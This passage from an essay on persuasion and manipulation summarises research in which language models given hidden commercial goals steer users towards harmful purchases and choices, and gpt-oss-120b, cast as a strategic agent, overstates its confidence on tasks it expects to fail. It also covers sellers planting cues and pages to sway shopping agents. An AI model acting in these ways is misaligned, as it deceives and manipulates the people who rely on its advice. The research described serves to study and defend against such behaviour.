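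It is still imperfect, because a longer description may contain real information about a book, and a shopper can sensibly prefer the book they know most about. In a real shop, sponsorship would also carry some information, because sellers decide what to promote. They might pay to advertise the products that suit a shopper best, or the ones that would not sell otherwise.

The hotel game also has right answers, and accepting the hotel that averages 4.17 is a mistake. But whether a novel suits a reader is a matter of taste, and all five books on the screen closely matched the request. The 61.2 percent figure therefore measures how often shoppers chose the book the chatbot promoted, not whether they were worse off.

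Finally, each eBook shopper made one choice in one session and never found out how good the other books were. Receivers in the hotel game could learn from ten rounds of results, and their senders had a reputation to protect. Regular customers might become more suspicious over time, or come to trust a chatbot whose suggestions they had enjoyed.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

Other experiments have a right answer, or at least one the researchers chose in advance. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people each made three hypothetical decisions. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist,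 one that was over budget, and one whose subscription fees would exceed the budget over time.

Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. The neutral version of the adviser tried to help. A manipulative version secretly favoured one harmful option, and its instructions awarded it 100 points if the user came to prefer that option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third version had the same aim but also received a list of established psychological tactics. All three versions received the participant's answers to a short personality test.

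| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful purchases, 35.8 percent with the neutral adviser and 62.3 percent with an adviser that had a hidden aim. These would reduce the gap from 33 points to 27, which is still large. But many people also moved to a harmful purchase after talking to the neutral adviser, so the harmful options must have been fairly attractive, or the neutral adviser was not very good. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that the neutral adviser may have had biases of its own.

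Giving the adviser a list of tactics did not make it more effective at changing decisions, and may have made its motive easier to spot. In their comments on the purchases, 29 percent of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the adviser had the list, compared with 13 percent when it had only the hidden aim and none when it was neutral. Even so, 79 percent of those who discussed purchases with the adviser that had the list found it helpful.

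*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Gemini 3 Pro received a hidden goal in conversations about investments, food supplements or public policy. One version of its instructions also called for manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, while the other prohibited deception and invented facts. The comparison group read cards that also favoured one side, so the experiment measures the effect of a conversation relative to one-sided reading material.

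In the investment task, participants divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the American version) between a safe fund and a risky one. Both versions of Gemini changed more minds than the cards did. They also persuaded more participants to stake a small bonus, which participants believed could double or halve, on the strategy they had chosen. The manipulative version was significantly better than the other version at strengthening an existing preference, but not significantly better at reversing a preference or getting people to stake the bonus.

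The results for supplements were weaker. Only the manipulative version reversed more preferences than the cards did. The version with just a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had, and neither version had a significant effect on whether people gave up part of their bonus for a trial.

Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues only in the conversations about public policy. The cues appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when the AI was told to use them and in 8.8 percent when it wasn't, yet the two versions were about equally persuasive on that subject. This result and those of Sabour and colleagues suggest that an adviser's aim often matters more than whether it uses recognisable tricks. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so figures from American shoppers may not apply elsewhere.

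An adviser may be able to promote a product without arguing for it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) examines an assistant that steers shoppers through the question it asks them. In one example, a shopper is choosing between two pairs of headphones with the same battery life. The first pair scores 10 for comfort and the second scores 4, but the second is far better on another feature. If the first pair is sponsored, the assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about the other feature can honestly answer "comfort", and a recommender with no information about the sponsorship then suggests the first pair, which is the wrong one for that shopper.

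Li tested this on 40 cases with simulated shoppers whose preferences were fixed in advance. The sponsored product was chosen in 40 percent of cases after a neutral question and in 70 percent after a slanted one. The slanted question left the shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. A language model that checked 20 of these conversations judged every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said. But the assistant asked slanted questions only when told to leave out the rival's strength. When it was told only that the platform would benefit from a sale and that it should stay helpful, the choices did not change. These results show that the method can work, but not that real assistants use it or that it would work on people.

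### Advertising in chatbots

Researchers wrote the instructions in all of these experiments, while the companies that run popular chatbots describe milder practices. OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the first format as a company's name, logo and link in a labelled "sponsored" section beneath the chat. Plus and Pro subscribers see no ads. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced a second format, which shows pictures of products while ChatGPT generates an image. OpenAI says ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

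OpenAI's advertising revenue was running at an annual rate of $1 billion in late August, less than 200 days after the launch, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. It gives the number of countries with ads as 89, while The Information gives 83. Salvi and colleagues note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called advertising a "last resort".

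Google shows advertisements with the AI summaries in its search results. Amazon and Walmart have their own shopping assistants, Rufus and Sparky. Even if nobody pays for placement in its assistant, a retailer has a commercial interest in what customers buy, because it earns more from some products than from others.

If ChatGPT's advertisements work as OpenAI describes, they are closer to the placement conditions in the eBook experiments than to the persuasion conditions. Placement had little effect on what people chose, and the advertisements may have even less because they appear outside the answer. The large effects came from telling the model to favour certain products. Shoppers can't see those instructions, though they can see where an advertisement appears. Salvi and colleagues note that outsiders would also find it hard to audit such a system without access to its objectives and logs.

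Companies have a financial reason to go further. At the end of August, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, and OpenAI was earning less than a dollar a year in advertising revenue from each.

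## Measuring what readers lose

In the bookshop experiment, 61 percent of shoppers chose a book that the chatbot promoted, but this doesn't show that they lost anything, because persuasion can lead a reader to a good choice. Readers can also make mistakes and still be better off than if they had heard nothing, and a message can leave them worse off even if nobody manipulated them.

### Persuasion, mistakes, losses and manipulation

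The earlier example with 200 hotels, half of them good, illustrates the differences. The receiver gains 1 point by accepting a good hotel and loses 1.5 by accepting a bad one, so without reviews he would decline them all and earn zero.

Suppose he reads a positive review of a good hotel and books it. The review has persuaded him, and he has made no mistake.

Now suppose a sender shows him one randomly chosen review of each hotel. He accepts 110 hotels, of which 30 are bad, and declines 20 good ones. He makes 50 wrong choices, but he gains 80 points from the good hotels he accepts and loses 45 on the bad ones, which leaves him 35 points better off than without the sender.

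He can also be worse off without any manipulation. Suppose guests of bad hotels write positive reviews 60 percent of the time, rather than the 30 percent he expects, and the sender still picks reviews at random. He then accepts 80 good hotels and 60 bad ones and loses 10 points overall, which is worse than he would have done with no reviews.

A travel agent might pretend that a hotel has only one room left, and the customer might hurry to book it and have a wonderful stay. The customer would have benefited even though the agent manipulated him. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish *process harm*, which manipulation causes by undermining a person's reasoning, from *outcome harm*, which occurs only if the person then believes or does something against his own interests.

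Their experiments measured how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. The researchers call this persuasive efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy because honest arguments can also change minds. They could not ethically cause participants serious harm, so they used small stakes as a stand-in.

### Splitting the loss in two

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) describes how to measure a receiver's loss and separate it by cause. It compares the average payoffs of a receiver with an honest sender, a sophisticated receiver with the actual sender, and a credulous receiver with the actual sender.

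total loss = (honest − sophisticated) + (sophisticated − credulous)

The first difference is *information destruction*, the loss that occurs because the message has become less informative. Even a fully sophisticated receiver cannot recover it. The second is *exploitation loss*, the further amount a receiver loses by trusting the message too much.

In the hotel example, a receiver who sees one random review earns 35 points over 200 hotels, or 0.175 per hotel. When a greedy sender has seven reviews to choose from, the sophisticated receiver declines every hotel and earns 0. The credulous receiver accepts nearly every hotel and loses 0.188 per hotel. Compared with seeing one random review, the credulous receiver is worse off by 0.363 per hotel, 0.175 from information destruction and 0.188 from exploitation.

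The proportions depend on how many reviews the sender has to choose from.

| Reviews to choose from | Credulous receiver earns | Sophisticated receiver earns | Information destruction | Exploitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.172 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.071 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.071 |
| 7 | −0.188 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.188 |
| 20 | −0.249 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.249 |

A sender with three reviews to choose from already removes almost all of the value of reading one, and a sceptical receiver does no better than a credulous one. Beyond three reviews, information destruction stops growing because a sophisticated receiver can always decline and earn zero. Exploitation loss keeps growing towards 0.25, the amount a receiver loses by accepting every hotel.

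The measured loss also depends on using a random review as the honest benchmark. The next table varies only what the receiver would otherwise have had, with the same greedy sender and seven reviews.

| Compared with | Receiver would earn | Information destruction | Exploitation loss | Share due to destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0.188 | 0% |
| One random review | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.188 | 48% |
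| All seven reviews | 0.404 | 0.404 | 0.188 | 68% |
| The hotel's true quality | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.188 | 73% |

Exploitation loss is the same in every row because it compares two receivers who face the same sender. Information destruction makes up anywhere from none to nearly three quarters of the loss, depending on the benchmark, so its share is hard to interpret unless the benchmark is stated.

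Information destruction can be negative when the benchmark is a random review, because a sender who wants to inform can choose a review that is more informative than a random one. The honest sender described earlier has a positive review to show for almost every good hotel. She shows one for a bad hotel only if all seven guests liked it, which happens for about one in 4,600 bad hotels. Her receiver earns almost 0.5 points per hotel, far more than he would from random reviews.

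### An AI that overstates its confidence

Arghal and colleagues developed this method for confidence reports, not reviews. In their game, the sender is an AI agent that reports how likely it is to succeed at a task, and the receiver decides whether to delegate the task or do it himself. A completed task is worth 1 to him. Doing it himself always works, but the effort lowers his payoff by 0.50. If he delegates, he pays a fee of 0.10, which the sender keeps even if it fails at the task.

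The sender has an 85 percent chance of success on easy tasks and a 15 percent chance on hard ones. The receiver earns an average of 0.75 by delegating an easy task and 0.05 by delegating a hard one, compared with 0.50 by doing the task himself. He therefore loses 0.45 when he delegates a hard task, nearly twice the 0.25 he gains when he delegates an easy one.

The game lasts two rounds. The receiver doesn't know whether the sender is honest or how capable it is, and he sees its performance only if he delegates. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If every high report were true, the receiver would blame any failure on bad luck, so the sender could bluff on a hard task without damaging its reputation.

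They tested this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. In each trial they told the model its true chance of success, so it couldn't overstate its confidence by mistake. Over about 4,000 trials, the model claimed high confidence on 98 percent of the easy tasks and on 56 percent of the hard ones, which it knew it would probably fail. But the instructions told it to maximise its payoff and cast it as a "strategic" agent, whose reports need not be true, so the 56 percent doesn't measure how often it would bluff in ordinary use.

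Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much a receiver would lose from these reports. On average, a credulous receiver lost 68 percent of what he could have gained by delegating to an honest sender. Information destruction, meaning that the reports had become less informative, accounted for 71 percent of this loss, and the rest came from trusting the reports too much.

Information destruction accounted for 59 percent of the loss when the receiver thought the sender had a 10 percent chance of being honest, and 95 percent when he thought the chance was 90 percent. His beliefs about senders are correct in this calculation. If nearly all senders are honest, a receiver who knows about the bluffs still does best by acting on most high reports, so the knowledge gains him little.

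The total loss depends heavily on how capable the senders are. Suppose every sender is strategic and has low ability, so that only 20 of every 100 tasks are easy for it. With honest reports, the receiver would gain 5 points per round from those 20 tasks, or 10 points over two rounds. In the first round, the sender bluffs on about 45 of the 80 hard tasks, and a credulous receiver loses 20 points. In the second, it bluffs on all 80, and he loses 36. His total loss of 56 points is more than five times what he could have gained from honest reports. If every sender has high ability, he loses only 36 percent of the possible gains. He breaks even when about 64 percent of strategic senders have high ability.

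These figures depend on several choices. The researchers measured the model's reports only in the first round. About two thirds of the loss arises in the second, where they assumed that a strategic sender always claims high confidence. The receiver is a formula that applies Bayes' rule, so the results don't show how much a person would lose. The honest sender used for comparison reveals exactly which tasks are easy, as in the bottom row of the hotel table. Destruction accounts for 73 percent of the loss in that row, but the similarity to 71 percent is a coincidence. Destruction's share would be smaller if the comparison used a less informative honest sender.

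Sophistication also helps reliably only if the receiver is right about whom he faces. When more than 73 percent of strategic senders had high ability, credulous receivers did better than receivers who knew the reporting rule but misjudged the senders, because those who misjudged them refused too much good help. A wrong belief about hotels can have the same effect. If 80 percent of hotels are good but a receiver thinks only half are, he declines everything when he knows the sender is greedy. A credulous receiver with the same wrong belief accepts nearly everything and earns 0.52 points per hotel.

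In a second experiment, which used real tasks, the model answered 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions and reported its confidence in each answer, both in the game and outside it. Outside the game, its average confidence was 28.5 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In the game, the gap was 13.9 points, and more than half of its reports were exactly 100 percent. A receiver could correct for a sender that always adds ten points, but if right and wrong answers both get a report of 100 percent, he can't use the reports to tell them apart.

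When the model reported at least 90 percent confidence, it was right 87 percent of the time outside the game and 74 percent of the time in it. Its overall accuracy also fell by 6 points, for reasons the researchers could not identify, so some of this drop may come from worse answers rather than worse reports of confidence.

### What the experiments with people can detect

In Raifer and colleagues' simulated hotel games, the correlation between senders' and receivers' average payoffs was −0.76. Receivers who faced a sender using tree search were among the lowest earners, and those whose sender followed the honest rule or sent the median review earned the most.

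This correlation is a poor measure of how much persuasion harms receivers. An extra sale helps the receiver if the hotel is good and hurts him if it is bad, so the correlation depends on which hotels the more successful senders happen to sell. In the test with people, the greedy rule both outsold tree search and left receivers with more points. Two senders are too few to overturn the wider pattern of receivers doing worse with more successful senders, especially with so much luck in the receivers' scores. The correlation also doesn't show how many points receivers lose, or whether they would have done better without a sender.

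The payoffs are more informative. A receiver who knew which hotels to accept would earn 5.6 points, and a sophisticated receiver facing the greedy rule would expect about 4.0, so the loss from information destruction is about 1.6 points. A credulous receiver would accept the same nine hotels as the sophisticated one, so there is no exploitation loss.

Yet the people who faced the greedy rule averaged 2.21, almost 1.8 points less than either of the two ideal readers in the decomposition. The random draw of scores would typically move this average by about 0.4 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Some people accepted the worst hotel. Others declined hotels worth taking, so part of the loss came from too little trust rather than exploitation.

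The closest measure of loss in the eBook experiments is whether shoppers kept the book they chose when Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead. They kept it about equally often in every condition, which is weak evidence that they lost nothing.

The offer detects a loss only if it lowers the book's value to the shopper from above $1 to below it. Suppose each shopper the chatbot redirected ended up with a book worth 50 cents less to them. About a third of shoppers kept their book when offered $1, and almost nobody did when a pilot offered $2, so roughly a third seem to have valued it at between $1 and $2. If their valuations were spread evenly over that range, about one in six redirected shoppers would switch to the cash. The chatbot redirected about a third of all shoppers, so the overall share keeping the book would fall by just under 6 points. With about 400 people in each condition,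 a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues chose this sample size to detect differences of about 10 points in how often people picked sponsored books.

The timing is a bigger problem. Shoppers decided right after the chatbot had praised the book, so their valuation included whatever the praise had led them to believe. The credulous receiver in the hotel example would pass the same test. He expects to gain 0.32 points from each hotel he accepts, so he would refuse 0.30 points to give one up, but he actually loses 0.20 points on average. His confidence shows that the sender persuaded him, and he can't discover the loss until he has stayed at the hotels.

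Satisfaction is no better as a measure. Shoppers who used a chatbot rated the experience higher than those who used the search page, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. A better test would be to survey people after they finish the book and compare their answers with those of people who chose without a sales pitch.

### Is a selected review manipulation?

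Payoffs can't show whether a sender manipulated someone, because that depends on how she influenced him. Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, and their main accounts differ on whether a sender who shows only the best of seven true reviews is being manipulative.

On a common account, manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates this with an imagined subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a drink without deliberating. But the credulous receiver reads the selected review, considers what it implies about the hotel and acts on his conclusion, and the greedy sender relies on this reasoning. Taken strictly, the account therefore implies that she does not manipulate him.

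A looser definition, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, is too broad because it includes dressing up for a job interview. The philosopher Moti Gorin proposes a more promising one, in which manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. This fits the greedy sender well, since she shows glowing reviews whether the hotel is good or bad.

Other accounts of manipulation focus on the target's weaknesses. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) quotes a definition of manipulation as intentional and covert influence over people that works by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Enke's experiment suggests one such vulnerability, which is that many people forget about evidence they can't see. A seller who shows the best review because she knows this is exploiting it, but a seller who has never thought about it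 is harder to accuse, even though her customers lose just as much. The customers in the first hotel experiment also didn't know that there were six other reviews, so they were missing a fact, which is different from reasoning badly.

What may be the most influential account defines manipulation as *hidden influence*, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The agent's selection was hidden from those customers, so it was manipulation on this account, but it would no longer be once she explained how she chooses. Her explanation wouldn't end the customers' loss, however. In the experiment by Farina and colleagues, receivers knew that the sender had picked one ball from fifty and still corrected too little.

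In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) objects that this account makes victims responsible for spotting the influence, when regulators should deal with the people exerting it. He also gives counterexamples, such as an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies. Buyers may know exactly why the agent did it and still be drawn in.

Manipulation can also be defined as trickery, an attempt to give someone a false belief or another faulty state of mind. This can include attention to the wrong things, so it would cover an agent who uses praise for the view to distract from complaints about a tiny pool. The difficulty is that this definition requires an intention to trick. If a website owner lets software test several designs and automatically keep whichever sells most, the winning design may mislead customers without anyone intending it to.

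Klenk's own proposal is to look at why the sender chose a particular means of influence. Influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and the sender did not choose it to reveal reasons to the other person. The greedy rule and tree search both meet this description, because they pick reviews for their power to sell. The honest rule does not, because its choice of review shows the receiver whether the hotel is good. The test also applies to programs without intentions, since it can look at what a selection rule is for.

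This seems the best account for automated senders, but it may cover too much. The sender in the earlier example publicly commits to recommending every good hotel and two in three bad ones. She counts as manipulative because she chose that rule to sell the most hotels. Yet her receiver knows the rule, draws the right conclusion and does no worse than he would without her, so it is odd to call him a victim of manipulation. Someone who thinks manipulation must impair a person's judgement will want to add that condition, and must then decide whether a disclosed greedy rule meets it when most people correct for it too little.

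### The case that AI persuasion is benign

In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford argues that the persuasive power of language models is good news. He draws on two large 2025 experiments on political opinions, by Lin and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues. In the second, researchers told models to use various persuasion techniques, and the most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence. Whatever the instruction, messages with more information persuaded people more, while tailoring them to the individual added little. Stafford concludes that models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and have no special words that change minds without them.

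Stafford adds that persuasion against the facts should be hard to sustain, because people will stop trusting models that mislead them, and someone who hears one side of a case will usually hear the other. He also reports that the more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. But inaccuracy did not itself predict persuasion, and telling models to persuade regardless of the truth did not make them more persuasive. He compares this to the formal definition of bullshit, in which a speaker cares how something sounds and not whether it is true. This is close to what Klenk calls manipulation.

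The argument is a good answer to fears of irresistible mind control, but it holds up less well when the sender selects the evidence. The greedy sender also persuades entirely with evidence, and because each review is real, a fact-checker would find nothing to correct. The credulous receiver responds as he should if the reviews were a fair sample, and loses 0.188 points per hotel. Whether evidence-based persuasion is good for readers therefore depends on how the sender chose the evidence.

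Persuasion may also work differently in shopping than in politics. In the eBook experiments, Salvi and colleagues measured the style of the chatbots' descriptions with standard text-analysis software. Under plain persuasion, descriptions of sponsored books scored 23 percentile points higher on confident language than those of other books, and 7 points lower on analytical language. The researchers contrast this with earlier work in which persuasion relied mainly on evidence. Loss of trust also offers little protection to someone who buys one book and never learns how good the others were.

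Stafford's point about hearing both sides is stronger. Suppose a rival with access to the same seven reviews shows the receiver the worst one, alongside the greedy sender's best. For most hotels, he sees one positive and one negative review. Even a credulous receiver declines these, because if both reviews were random picks, the hotel would have only a 43 percent chance of being good. Both reviews are positive only if all seven guests were happy, as they were at 21 of the 100 good hotels and almost none of the bad ones. He accepts those and earns 0.105 points per hotel, the same as a sophisticated receiver. Competition removes the exploitation loss and restores more than half of the information he would have had from a random review. In the bookshop, however, one chatbot described both the sponsored book and its competitors.

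## Protecting readers

A greedy sender does less harm when a rival can show the reader her hotel's worst review, but most recommendations reach readers without a rival's reply. Other protections include making deceptive senders lose future sales, letting the reader check the sender's claims, informing or training him, having a program read the messages for him, and banning some messages.

### Punishing a sender who misleads

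A buyer who deals with a seller only once can't punish her for a bad product, but a platform that sees all of her sales can. *Reputation-based Persuasion Platforms* (Arieli, Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2023) models a platform that knows how much each buyer would gain from a good product and decides how much of this to reveal to the seller. For some buyers, it also requires her to recommend only good products. If one of these buyers buys a bad product on her recommendation, the platform expels her permanently.

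In their numerical example, half of the products are good and the seller earns 1 per sale. A seller who is always truthful sells only the good ones, so she earns an average of 0.5 per round. After expulsion she earns 0.1 per round elsewhere. Lying about one bad product therefore gains her 1 now and costs her 0.4 in every later round, so the threat keeps her honest if she expects at least 2.5 more rounds. (If δ is the weight she gives each round relative to the one before, the condition is δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.5, or δ of at least about 0.71.)

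Honesty is this easy to enforce only because the platform always discovers the lie and expulsion greatly reduces the seller's earnings. If the platform discovered only 30 percent of sales made by lying, the seller would have to expect more than eight further rounds for honesty to be in her interest. If she could return under a new name and earn 0.45 per round instead of 0.1, she would have to expect 20, even if the platform discovered every lie.

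When sellers are too impatient, the platform cannot demand honesty towards every buyer and has to choose whom to protect. The buyers in the example gain either 0.1 or 0.7 from a good product and lose 1 from a bad one. Those who gain 0.1 stop following recommendations if the seller lies about more than 10 percent of bad products, while those who gain 0.7 tolerate lies about up to 70 percent. Arieli and colleagues approximated the best policy for the platform and found that, as sellers become less patient, it tends to reserve honest treatment for the buyers who gain 0.1, which leaves the least protection for the buyers whom sellers can mislead most often.

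The model can allow for feedback that is sometimes wrong, but permanent expulsion is then a harsh penalty. Even an excellent hotel occasionally disappoints a guest, so a platform that expelled agents after a single bad stay would soon expel honest ones. If it waited for several bad stays, greedy agents would stay on the platform longer.

Reputation also offers little protection against a chatbot that steers readers from one acceptable product to another. A reader who enjoys a sponsored novel sees no reason to complain, even if the chatbot talked him out of one he would have liked more. The platform can record a bad purchase, but neither it nor the reader learns whether he would have preferred the other novel.

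### Scores that miss most lies

Most platforms publish a score instead of expelling sellers, and a score can be wrong in a predictable direction. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, consider a seller of refurbished phones. When she admits that a phone is poor, her honesty goes on the record. When she calls a poor phone excellent, the lie goes on the record only if somebody detects it. If she lies about a share *u* of poor phones and the platform detects a share γ of the lies, her honesty score settles at

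(1 − *u*) / (1 − *u* + γ*u*)

Suppose she lies about half of her poor phones and the platform detects 30 percent of lies. Out of 100 poor phones, the record contains 50 honest descriptions and 15 detected lies, so her score is 50/65, or 77 percent.

In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's main example, this is her most profitable strategy. Thirty percent of the phones are good, and a typical buyer loses as much from a poor phone as he gains from a good one. Out of 100 phones, she describes 65 as excellent, of which 30 are good and 35 are poor. A buyer who trusts the 77 percent score thinks such a phone has a 65 percent chance of being good, but the correct figure is 46 percent. She sells about 42 phones. If buyers knew the detection rate and corrected for it, she could sell at most 30, so their trust in the score raises her sales by 41 percent.

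Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove that when a seller's score adjusts slowly, repeatedly building up a good score and then exploiting it by lying earns no more than holding the score at one well-chosen level. In their simulations, exceptions arise when demand is seasonal or when changing behaviour has a fixed cost. A platform that watches only for sellers who suddenly turn dishonest could therefore miss the potentially more profitable strategy of lying at a steady rate. These results come from a model that assumes buyers take the score at face value.

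A platform that can estimate its detection rate could correct the score before publishing it, since few buyers would do the calculation themselves. But even a perfect honesty score would not expose the greedy sender in the hotel game, because every review she shows is real. To discipline her, the platform would have to record how the stays turned out.

### Checking claims before the sale

Verification can protect a reader even if he never meets the sender again. In practice he can check some claims and not others. A used-car buyer can look up a service record, for instance, but he can't easily find out how roughly the last owner drove. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, built a game called MixTalk to study this mixture, with language models in both roles. It works as follows:

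1. The sender learns the true values of 12 or 24 attributes of a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. Half of the attributes are checkable.
2. She writes a message. Each explicit claim costs her a little, and she may leave attributes out.
3. The receiver reads it and can pay to check some claims. The limit is between two and four checks in the smaller games and between three and eight in the larger ones.
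4. He estimates every attribute. He earns more the more accurate he is, minus the cost of his checks. She gains when he overestimates some attributes and when he is accurate about others, and she pays a penalty if a fully reliable check contradicts her.

Five models played both roles, and each pairing played 90 games at each size. To test how checking affects the sender, Mahmud and colleagues changed the rules for one pairing, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. In a cheap-talk version, claims carried no penalty and the receiver could not check them. In a disclosure version, the receiver saw the true value of every attribute the sender mentioned.

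With cheap talk, the sender invented and exaggerated much more. With disclosure, it almost stopped inventing things and left out unfavourable attributes instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with disclosure, less accurate in ordinary MixTalk and least accurate with cheap talk. Verification therefore helped the receiver despite the sender's omissions.

The comparison rests on only one pair of models, and the cheap-talk version removed both the checks and the cost of making claims. Senders have a reason to make more claims when claims are free, so removing the cost may explain some of the extra invention.

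Economic theory suggests that a receiver should assume omitted attributes are poor. The models barely did this. In the smaller games, their estimates of omitted attributes were only slightly below the average for such cases. In the larger games, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-4.1-mini hardly lowered their estimates at all. Some leniency is reasonable in MixTalk, because a sender may leave out a good attribute to save the cost of claiming it. Still, the models' behaviour resembles that of the people in Jin and colleagues' experiment, who lowered their estimates when information was withheld, but not by enough.

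Mahmud and colleagues also tried to improve the receiver with written guidance. They identified the best-performing receiver in each game, calculated how often these receivers had checked each kind of claim, and added those rates to Grok's instructions with a suggested spending limit. Grok's payoff as a receiver rose by 0.8 percent in the smaller games and 6.5 percent in the larger ones, mainly because it spent less on checks. Its estimates were about as accurate as before.

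For online reviews, the obvious check is whether the reviewer bought the product. This stops senders from inventing reviews but does much less to stop them from showing only favorable ones. In the earlier hotel example, it would reduce the number of bad hotels with a positive review only from 100 to 92, because a greedy sender can nearly always find a genuine positive review among the seven. A booking site would help readers far more if it also stopped the sender from choosing which review to show, for instance by showing all seven.

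### Labels, warnings and practice

A shopper who sees a "Sponsored" label learns the sender's motive, but to correct his belief he also needs to know how that motive affected the message. Suppose a positive hotel review carries the notice "This agent earns a commission". The notice is true whether the agent chose from two reviews or from twenty, but the correct belief is 65 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second. The reader can't work out from the notice how far to lower his estimate. Receivers in Thaler and colleagues' experiment knew how the sender was paid and still corrected too little.

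In the eBook experiments, Salvi and colleagues predicted that labels and a warning would reduce the chatbot's influence, but the drop was under six percentage points and could have been due to chance. This may be partly because the labels appeared on the promoted books, while the chatbot also influenced shoppers by describing the other books dully and warning about them. Shoppers who discounted everything the chatbot wrote about the labelled books would still have been misled about the others.

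A notice about the selection itself, such as "The seller chose this review from seven", would be more useful. A sophisticated reader could calculate the correct 52 percent from it. But people use only part of such information. When receivers in Farina and colleagues' experiment knew that the sender had picked one ball from fifty, they lowered their guesses by about two thirds of the right amount. Enke's on-screen reminder to think about unseen numbers cut neglect of them by about half, which suggests that a notice should mention the missing reviews. However, Enke's participants already knew the rule that hid the numbers, and a reminder alone wouldn't tell readers the seller's rule for choosing a review.

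Notices can also make readers too suspicious. A hotel can be good even if the agent earns a commission on it, so a customer who refuses every labelled offer will turn down good hotels as well as bad ones. A customer would also turn down good hotels if he read an honest agent's glowing reviews as if a greedy agent had picked the best of seven.

Practice with feedback works better than general information, but it works slowly. Receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment needed about thirty rounds to stop overestimating what senders had withheld. They may only have learned what to guess after a blank message, which would help little against a sender who hides things differently. Players of the phone game needed about six games for each travel agent, which suggests that experience with one agent did not fully prepare them for the next.

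Ordinary shopping offers far less practice than these games. A traveller may book a few hotels a year through different sites, and someone who buys a vacuum cleaner may not need another for ten years. Shoppers could practise on a simulated seller that reveals the hidden reviews after each choice, but none of these experiments tested whether such training changes what people buy later.

### An AI that reads for the buyer

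A program could do much of the correcting for the reader. It can read every published review, compare several shops, and look up a seller's record. In the hotel example, reading all seven reviews would turn a credulous reader's loss into a gain of about 0.4 points per hotel. The program still couldn't recover unpublished reviews, and it would have trouble telling genuine reviews from invented ones.

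Sellers can also influence the program. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much one sentence in a product listing is worth to the seller when a language model does the shopping. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence such as "Only a few left in stock" to one listing. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it half the time. If that took a 10 percent increase, the sentence was worth 10 percent of the price.

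The audit covered headphones and coffee machines, with 113,472 trials on seven models. Six of the tested sentences won at least 95 percent of choices when prices were equal, so they would look equally persuasive in an ordinary test. But the extra amount each would let a seller charge ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent of the price, or from less than $2 to more than $21 on a $100 pair of headphones.

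Some of this influence is reasonable. If two products are otherwise identical, a buyer can sensibly prefer the one that 10,000 customers chose, provided the claim is true. The clearest evidence of a mistake comes from a test of framing in the strict sense, in which both listings stated the same fact. One read "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". The models paid one of the largest premiums in the audit for the first wording.

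Buecheler and colleagues also found that models favoured whichever product they saw first, so the platform could influence them too by choosing the order. They separately tested Jev, a model that outputs the probability of each choice instead of text. It resisted most of the sentences but not the strongest claims of popularity. The main set of models included GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so newer shopping agents may respond differently. The audit also had no human shoppers for comparison, so it can't show whether a person would do better by delegating the choice.

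Sellers have good reason to tailor their writing to these programs. Buecheler and colleagues cite research in which specially written web pages made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit competitors' products. As more sellers did this, the assistants recommended all of these sellers' products less often.

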